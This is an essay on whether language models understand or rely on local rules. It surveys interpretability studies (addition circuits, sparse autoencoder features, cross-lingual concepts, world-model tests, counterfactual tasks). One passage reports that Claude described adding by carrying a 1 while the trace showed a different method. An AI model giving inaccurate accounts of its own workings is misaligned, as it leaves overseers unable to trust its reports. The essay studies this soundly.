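To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with activations computed from the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. (A rise of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by about 2.7, if the other's score stays the same.)

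| What they put in for the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's full activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| The nine quantities of the helix | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Nine powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on) | 3.09 |

The helix's nine quantities have nearly the same effect as the full activations, which contain 4,096 numbers. The helix explains less in some other tasks. When the model solved x − a = 0, which only requires repeating a, the helix's effect was 4.56 out of a possible 6.70, slightly less than that of the nine directions of greatest variation. So the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

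In the third study, Anthropic researchers used the method of *Circuit Tracing* to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what amounts to one entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct answer, and the model never has to carry a 1.

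These paths describe Claude only approximately, because the method traces them in a replacement model that imitates Claude and is easier to interpret. But the researchers tested part of the description by intervening on Claude itself.

### Do these findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than the titles do. A unit that responds to every number ending in 8 has a period of 10, so we can describe it either as a local rule about last digits or as a point on the cycle of length 10. Similarly, a rule about even numbers corresponds to a point on the cycle of length 2, and a rule about a range corresponds to a section of the spring. Claude's two paths can also be described either way, as a few local rules or as a rough position on the spring combined with an exact position on one cycle.

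The two groups also focused on different steps of the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J represents a and b as helices and later represents a + b as a helix too, but they say they don't know how it gets from the first two to the third. Local rules could perform that step. Nikankin and colleagues mostly describe units that turn a nearly finished calculation into an answer. A unit can respond to answers between 150 and 180 only if the model has already estimated the answer, so it can't be a shallow reaction to the text of the problem.

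A unit can also easily match a rule. Nikankin and colleagues tried many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and counted a unit as a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the unit most. They acknowledge that people chose these categories. A high share of matches is less surprising with so many possible rules, but the number of rules doesn't explain why switching off the matching units hurt performance most on the problems those rules cover.

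Researchers still dispute how widely the method applies. A general algorithm for addition should work about as well for 236 + 159 as for 36 + 59. The two studies report the following accuracies for addition.

| Model | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (left) and Llama 3 8B (right) | 98.0% | 97% |

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B do far worse with larger numbers, as we would expect if their method covers only a limited range. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. If GPT-J has a clock algorithm, it may work only for two-digit numbers, which would make it a local rule with a fairly wide range. But different prompts may also explain some of the decline. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions because the models did significantly worse on bare sums, which Nikankin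 and colleagues used. The Llama models hardly declined at all, so a better model can handle both smaller and larger numbers, whatever its method.

A rule can also be local in one respect and general in another. The entry for 6 + 9 in Claude's addition table covers just one pair of last digits, but it becomes active even in texts with no plus sign. One such text was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the table. The texts have almost nothing in common except the addition, so it would be strange to call this a surface pattern.

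### Claude's account of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed no sign of it. The trace of this conversation contained the same two paths as before.

Sceptics can fairly say that Claude's explanation imitates explanations in the training data and doesn't report what happened inside the model. But this doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition. The explanation correctly describes a way to add, and describing a method is a different ability from reporting on oneself. Similarly, when Gemini explained its Brainfuck program, it described a correct program that it had not written.

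### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's predictions were consistent with one another, rather than examining its internals to find its method, as the work on addition does. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north, north", and trained networks to predict the next direction. The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but a network that inferred the map from the journeys could predict which turns are possible.

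By the usual measures, they seemed to have done so. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, the networks usually found the shortest route between two points, and probes could recover the taxi's current location from the networks' activations.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to explain why correct next steps prove so little. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions, so the program will look almost perfect.

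We have to look further ahead to catch such a program. Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems that move between a finite number of states. The theorem implies that two states differ only if some sequence of steps is possible from one and not from the other. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. Distinction tests whether, for two routes that end at different intersections, the network finds the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

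Going east and then north may lead to the same corner as going north and then east, and a driver with a map knows that it no longer matters which way the taxi came. The network trained on random routes scored 100% on possible next turns but only 50% on compression, meaning that for half the pairs of routes to the same intersection, it allowed some continuation after one route and ruled it out after the other.

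A single mistaken continuation is enough to fail a pair, so that result doesn't mean half the map was wrong. But two further results suggest the problem was serious. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each network's predictions, they got streets that run in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours on them. In Othello and logic puzzles, too, they found that networks that performed well had incoherent models of the task.

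"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network must have recovered the whole system if its next-step predictions are exactly right for every possible sequence. This is a precise and true version of the argument from prediction to understanding, but no real network meets the condition, and the networks trained on taxi rides show that a nearly perfect predictor can be far from recovering the street map. They also show that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that a network has recovered the map, because a network can encode where the taxi is without consistently representing where it can go next.

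### Orbits without a law of force

In 2025 Vafa and three co-authors asked a similar question about physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to continue such paths very accurately. One law explains all of them: two bodies attract each other with the force

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces, and had a program search for a simple formula that fitted its predictions. The program did not find Newton's law. The formulas it found made no physical sense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

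The planets' paths contain enough information to work out the inverse-square law. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r that takes time T to go round has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². If two planets orbit the same star and one is four times as far out, it takes eight times as long to go round. Its acceleration is therefore 4/8², or 1/16, of the other's, as the inverse-square law requires. But we only notice this if we compare the two planets, and a network that only has to continue each path may never need to compare them.

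This is weaker evidence for local rules than the taxi study. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton found the force that explains them, and Kepler's laws are general too. The network might have learned something like them and then failed because force was a new quantity. But then we might expect it to make the same mistake everywhere. Instead, the formula kept changing, which suggests that whatever the network learned about force in one set of solar systems didn't carry over to the next.

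### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues use two networks that draw the same skull to show how a network might do well without a unified rule. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to vary, and the other came from ordinary training on the finished picture.

A skull is roughly symmetrical, and a network can draw it in two ways. It can compute each point's colour from the point's height and its distance from the vertical centre line, so that one calculation draws both eyes. Or it can learn the left and right halves separately. The two pictures can be identical, but if we change the calculation behind an eye to make it larger, both eyes grow in the first network and only one grows in the second. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth without altering the rest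 of the picture. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that ought to be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. (Freeborn has proposed a similar hypothesis about understanding.)

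Fracture would matter most where data is sparse, because each piece needs its own examples. The clock network used one calculation for the whole table, so it got the other 70% of the sums right without training on them.

The comparison between the two skull networks wasn't even. Visitors to Picbreeder judged many variations of each picture, which favoured networks that vary in sensible ways. The trained network was given only one finished skull, with no examples of the mouth opening. A fairer test would train a network on many skulls with open and closed mouths. The clock network also shows that ordinary training can produce a unified rule when the data is rich enough and weight decay penalises a patchwork of local rules. It isn't known whether training on large amounts of text does the same, and the answer may differ by subject.

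### Do people use local rules too?

A common reply is that human skill is no different. Most adults know by heart that 6 + 9 is 15 and estimate larger sums. Many people are surprised to learn that Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, which is on the Pacific coast, so people's mental maps aren't coherent either. If understanding required a single general rule and a consistent map, hardly anyone would understand addition or geography.

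This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that local rules are incompatible with understanding. It doesn't show that people and networks are alike, because people can often use another method when their local rules don't cover a case. Someone who knows column addition can add two 40-digit numbers on paper, although nobody has memorised that sum. A driver with a mistaken belief about Reno can still work out another route when a street is closed. We should therefore compare what people and networks do in cases that their local rules don't cover.

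On this test, the taxi networks do badly. They could plan excellent routes but couldn't recover from a detour, which is exactly when a driver falls back on the map. A person who had only memorised a great many routes would have the same trouble, and we would say that this person doesn't know the city. (In fairness, a human driver can also read the street signs, while the networks had nothing but the list of turns.)

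Whether a large language model applies a general rule or many local ones probably depends on whether it can write out its work. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied answers that models had to give as a single token. Column addition only requires using the single-digit table and carrying a 1, over and over, so a model with a reliable table could combine its local rules into a general procedure by writing down each step. Claude could then fall back on the method it had described but not used. None of the three studies tested this, but the models that had learned programs from source code were more reliable when they wrote out the steps. Nikankin and colleagues add that their findings might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the schoolbook method depends on separating the digits.

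Even then, a model would differ from a person, who has usually stopped guessing once they start a column addition. Beckmann and Queloz point out that language models run many mechanisms in parallel, some general and some crude and local, and that this affects how far we can trust them. In a model, a guess and a calculation may both contribute to the same answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which of them decided it.

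## Do large language models have concepts that hold across languages and contexts?

The same part of Claude adds 6 and 9 in a bare sum and in a journal citation. If many of a model's internal states work across such different texts, that is a problem for the sceptical argument's third premise, which is that a model writing in an unfamiliar programming language has no concept for the symbols to map onto.

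To show that a model has a concept, researchers need to find an internal state that becomes active for the same thing in different wordings, languages and media, and stays inactive, or nearly so, for everything else. Beckmann and Queloz call these two conditions sensitivity and specificity. Changing the state should also change the output in the expected way.

### Finding features in a commercial model

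Examining single units reveals little about a model's concepts, because many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than units and stores each concept as a direction, which is a particular mix of many activations. A space with 4,096 dimensions can fit only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These interfere very little as long as only a few are in use at a time.

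A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

1. Researchers run text through the model and record its activations x at one layer for each token.
2. The autoencoder's first layer turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each feature. It replaces negative results with 0, so a feature is either inactive or active to some degree.
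3. The second layer tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and b is constant.
4. Training adjusts both layers to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features.
5. People or other models look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label.

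The second penalty keeps the descriptions short. Suppose there are only two activations and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart. The autoencoder can describe the activations (3, 0) as 3 units of a feature that points along the first axis. It can also describe them as 4 units of that feature and 1 unit of each of the others, because one unit of each of the three adds up to zero. Both descriptions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 3λ and the second 6λ.

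The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, but 65% of them stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. These accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

One feature is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active on average in each. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature from another study with an even wider range. It responds to the word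 for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes.

Features for code matter more to this dispute. One is active on a variable misspelt as `rihgt`, whether the program is in Python, C or Scheme, whose notation looks quite different. It is not active on the same misspelling in English directions, but it is active on other programming mistakes, such as dividing by zero, so it detects more than typos. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on the misspelt program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake.

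Another feature responds to functions that add. Suppose `foo` adds its two inputs and `goo` multiplies them. The feature is active on a third function, `bar`, if `bar` returns `foo(x, y)`, but not if it returns `goo(x, y)`. The researchers also switched the feature on while Claude read a program that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

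A sceptic needs evidence that models group programs by how they look rather than by what they do. The two definitions of `bar` differ by one letter, but this feature separates them by what they do. However, this is only one feature, and the published tests cover a handful of short programs in a familiar language.

### What the labels leave out

In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but an automated procedure rated the features found in it about as interpretable as those found in a trained network. This can happen because random weights still give each token its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to a particular word, and these are easy to label.

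Given this result, we can't infer concepts from a high interpretability score. The result weakens the evidence for the bridge feature less, because we wouldn't expect a random network to produce the same state for the bridge's Chinese and Greek names, and changing that network's activations wouldn't make it produce text about bridges. Most of the evidence for concepts therefore comes from the tests across languages and the interventions, which Templeton and colleagues ran on far fewer features than they could label.

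Feature labels can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online, objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the feature's strongest activations, and that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features are less specific when weakly active, but argue that strong activations have the most influence on the output. That seems right, but setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum shows its effect under extreme conditions, which may differ from its normal effect.

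The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The medium one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. So we shouldn't treat the number of features as the number of concepts Claude has.

Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test whether a feature responds to *every* mention of its subject than whether its subject is present when it responds. Their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Chemical elements that people often write about usually had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones didn't. A subject that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. The autoencoder learned from a mixture of text much like Claude's,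 so it may have missed concepts that Claude has, and we learn very little from failing to find a particular feature.

### Dallas, Texas and the opposite of small

A list of features doesn't show how a model combines them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same replacement-model method as in the work on addition. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

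The researchers tested this on Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin" would not use the state as an intermediate step. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked but sometimes took a stronger intervention, so the state features don't seem to be perfectly interchangeable with those for other places.

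Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. Features that respond to many languages handled the operation and the word, while others tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram for each language.

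If these parts really are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. Features for "hot" from an English prompt made it give the opposite of "hot" in French and Chinese, and swapping the language features changed only the language of the answer. Some of these changes pushed features far beyond their normal activity. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before the answer changed, and the researchers used six times.

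Whole paragraphs and their translations also activated many of the same features in the middle layers, but few in the first and last layers, where the model handles the words themselves. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that its researchers trained on different proportions of English. In those models too, changing a few language features in the last layers was enough to change the output language.

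Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The examples show that Claude can work this way, but not how often it does.

### Places and dates

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark investigated whether language models represent where places are. They gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the fit was about 0.91 (where 1 is perfect) for places around the world, but much worse for places within New York City. Other probes predicted dates, such as the years in which historical figures died, with a fit of about 0.84.

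When the researchers also left whole countries out of the probe's training, the probe tended to place a missing country's towns correctly relative to one another but put the country in the wrong place. This suggests that the model encodes the arrangement and that the probe had partly memorised how to convert it into degrees. But the study contains little evidence that the model uses these coordinates. Neighbouring towns also tend to appear in the same texts, so a model could group them without anything like a map. The results meet the condition of covering many cases much better than the condition of changing the output.

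### A common space for languages and code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models map different kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers. They compared the activations for 5,260 English sentences with those for professional Chinese translations in four models. A sentence's activations were closer to those for its translation than to those for an unrelated sentence, most clearly in the middle layers.

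Testing whether a model represents a sentence more like its translation than like an unrelated sentence is quite an easy test, because a sentence and its translation share a topic, names and numbers. A model that recorded only which things a sentence mentions would pass. We would learn more by testing whether the model represents "the dog bit the man" more like its own translation than like a translation of "the man bit the dog".

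The difference matters even more in code, where `a - b` and `b - a` contain the same parts. If we represent *a* by (1, 0) and *b* by (0, 1) and add them, as we do with a list of features, both orders give (1, 1). Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, suggest that models instead combine each item with its role before adding. If "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1), we multiply every number for the item by every number for its role. Adding the results gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the order *a*, *b*, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) for *b*, *a*.

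They tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Their formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models, including Qwen3-8B. This is decent evidence that models represent who does what to whom, at least in very simple sentences.

Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. They gave Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese texts. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next word was more likely than the Chinese word itself. The pattern was reversed in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and its middle-layer activations for English text were closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced,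 no language clearly dominated, but a sentence and its translation still produced similar activations.

For arithmetic, the activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other answers. When the models read code, the middle layers often favoured ordinary English words for what came next, including words the program's syntax wouldn't allow. Interventions that used English also predictably changed the output for other kinds of input, so the common space isn't just a side effect of training on a lot of English.

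In 2025, Kargaran and colleagues had two models based on Llama translate programs between 21 pairs of languages, and found that the middle layers favoured English words and programming-language keywords. They then looked for units specific to one of 11 programming languages. The units exclusive to a single language tended to be in the last layers. For languages that share a lot with several others, they couldn't isolate specific units. This is roughly what we would expect if a model has one set of programming concepts and several ways of writing them down. But these are well-known languages, so the study doesn't show whether a model connects an obscure language like Brainfuck to the same concepts.

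### Concepts that Claude can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests more directly whether different tasks use the same internal state. The researchers wanted to find states that a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it does. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

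where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The matrix J records how much a small change in each activation changes each number at the end, averaged over a thousand prompts. From it, the researchers get one direction for every token in Claude's vocabulary. Adding more of the "spider" direction generally makes Claude more likely to say "spider" at some point. The averaging filters out effects that depend on a single text.

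In one test, researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, the same kind of swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

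Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that Claude works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" simply contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also tried the same swap across questions about different facts. Replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if all three questions draw on one representation of the country. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The right new answer became Claude's first choice in 76 of the 192 swaps, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The test is demanding because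 a different wrong answer doesn't count, but the failure of most swaps at normal strength is some evidence against the idea that concepts work like interchangeable parts.

The results of another experiment don't clearly support either side. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

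So Claude has at least two ways of using the fact that a text is in Spanish, and the one that keeps its writing in Spanish doesn't depend on the concept it reports. This supports the sceptics in one respect, because a model can produce text of the right form without relying on the relevant concept. But it also shows that the concept may still be present. Something like this could explain why Gemini described a correct Brainfuck program but wrote a faulty one, though that is a guess, since we don't know Gemini's activations.

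The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. *J-Space*, an explainer by the company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### A missing concept or a missing mapping?

The results on familiar languages make it hard to maintain that models have no concepts of what code does. But a model could have a concept and still be unable to use it in a notation it has hardly seen. Take the Python statement `b = a`, which copies a value. In Brainfuck, the usual way to copy a cell into the next one, if the next two cells are empty, is

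`[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]`

The first loop empties the original cell into both of its neighbours, and the second moves one of the copies back. Someone who knows what copying is might still take some time to recognise it here. They may even know all eight commands, but they lack the mapping between the concept and the commands.

The mapping is itself a lot to learn, because the table of commands doesn't contain it. A model needs to see, or work out, a routine like this for every familiar operation. Sparse data could therefore cause exactly the failures that sceptics point to even if no concept is missing. The two explanations predict different results:

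| Test | The concept is missing | Only the mapping is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the same problem in Python | It fails | It succeeds |
| Ask for the steps in plain English | The steps are wrong | The steps are right |
| Look for a state that is active on copying or looping in familiar languages | There is none | There is one, but the rare code doesn't reliably activate it |
| Activate that state while the model reads the rare code | Not possible | The model predicts the result better |
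| Supply a ready-made routine for each operation | It doesn't help much | It helps a lot |

A model could also have both the concept and the mapping but lose its place in a long program. It should then do well on short programs and steadily worse on longer ones.

The coding experiments already address part of this question. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Python, so it clearly had the concepts those problems need. In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 improved greatly with a library of working tools but not with written advice. We would expect this if the model had the concepts but lacked a mapping from them to Brainfuck, although the library may also have helped by handling much of the bookkeeping. The library hardly helped Haiku 4.5, so either that model has a weaker grasp of the concepts or something else is limiting it.

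None of the studies of activations described here ran the tests in the third and fourth rows on a rare programming language. Researchers could train a probe to recognise loops in Python and JavaScript, then apply it to Brainfuck without further training. Code in brackets at the start of a Brainfuck program never runs, because the first cell is still 0, and programmers sometimes put comments there. These brackets could serve as a control, since a state that responds to the look of a loop should be active in them too, while a state that represents repetition should be active only in brackets whose code runs.

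Sceptics have a stronger case when a language relies on an idea with no close counterpart in familiar languages. On Befunge-98's grid, for example, a program may run the same character several times from different directions. A model may have no ready-made concept for that, only some of the parts. But without tools, models did better in Befunge-98 than in the other esoteric languages, so the unfamiliar idea can't have held them back more than Brainfuck's bookkeeping did.

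## What do failures on altered or new problems show?

Esoteric programming languages are an awkward test of whether a model has learned rules, because they are difficult as well as unfamiliar. A cleaner test changes a problem the model solves easily so that the same procedure still works but remembered answers don't. One example is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 10 stands for nine. To add 27 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine with 3 left over. We write the 3 and carry the 1, which makes 6 in the next column, so the answer is 63. Someone who has memorised ordinary sums will say 62, the base 10 answer. Someone who knows how carrying works only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

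If a model does equally well on the original and altered versions of a problem, it has probably learned the rule. If it does worse on the altered version, at least part of its success on the original depended on familiarity with it, unless the model misinterpreted the new instructions or the altered problem is harder.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks and on altered versions of them. For arithmetic, they used 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that a model had understood the instructions, they also asked it which number comes next in the given base (in base 9, 20 follows 18). The table gives the percentage GPT-4 got right.

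| Base | Next number | Sums, answered directly | Sums, step by step | Sums, step by step after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, but it got fewer than a quarter of base-9 sums right when it answered directly. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because base 8 is about as hard and GPT-4 got 82% of base-8 sums right. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, so GPT-4's accuracy seems to depend on how often a base appears in text.

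The last column shows that 16 worked examples close most of GPT-4's gap, though Wu and colleagues stress that some of it remains. The examples can't have done this by supplying the answers. Each one works through two sums of single digits, so all 16 cover at most 32 of the 81 possible pairs in base 9. GPT-4 must have applied the procedure to pairs it had not just seen. It apparently had a general method of addition that it couldn't reliably adapt to base 9 when given only a one-line instruction.

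GPT-4 did worse on other tasks. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list or text from 1 instead of 0, so `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Working step by step, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of 113 programs in Python but only 24.8% in ThonPy, although it got 90.9% of simple one-line checks right. In chess, the researchers swapped the starting positions of the bishops and knights and asked whether an opening was legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%, even though it named the new starting squares correctly every time. As with the grammar of Kalamang, the model could state a rule but made little use of it.

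Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Models that did better on the familiar tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, which we would not expect if their scores on the familiar tasks came only from memory. The results are for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of what models can do now.

### Unlikely answers

A test can also keep the rule the same and change only how likely the right answer is as a piece of text. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 12, "well" becomes "iqxx". The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says. But in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely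 one.

The familiarity of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the fact that models learn by predicting text, which counts in favour of their explanation. We can see why with Bayes' rule. If m is the coded message and a is a possible answer, then

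P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × P(m | a).

The first factor is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, and the second is how well it fits the code. The first makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because only one answer fits the code, but an unreliable decoder is left with several candidates. If the right answer fits the code four times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common as a sentence, the decoder assigns the wrong answer 25 times the probability of the right one.

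On this account, a model can have the rule and still produce a fluent wrong answer, because it applies the rule unreliably and fills in the rest with likely words. GPT-4's 13% accuracy on unlikely word sequences supports this reading, since it could hardly have guessed whole sequences without using the cipher.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of these tests with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the first letter, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter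 version. A gap reappeared on some harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

Researchers need much harder problems to produce such failures in newer models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) turn olympiad mathematics problems into templates. In one, a triangle's side lengths change while the solution steps stay the same. They report that altered problems can systematically mislead models including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. But they were looking for alterations that cause failures, so their results don't show how often such models fail on ordinary variations.

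### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a concept well usually understands it. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways.

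To define this formally, they let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f be a person's or model's interpretation of the concept. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of them must equal f\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its f agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just painted façades.

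Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed on 40% of requests to produce an example, 40% of requests to edit one, and about 28% of judgments about whether an example fit the concept. The paper reports the last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

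These are high failure rates for anyone who can define the concept, but we don't know how people would have done. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is convincing for some tasks but less so for others, since someone can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and be unable to write a line of iambic pentameter. The psychology examples came from Reddit posts that experts had labelled for biases, and a reader might reasonably disagree with a label.

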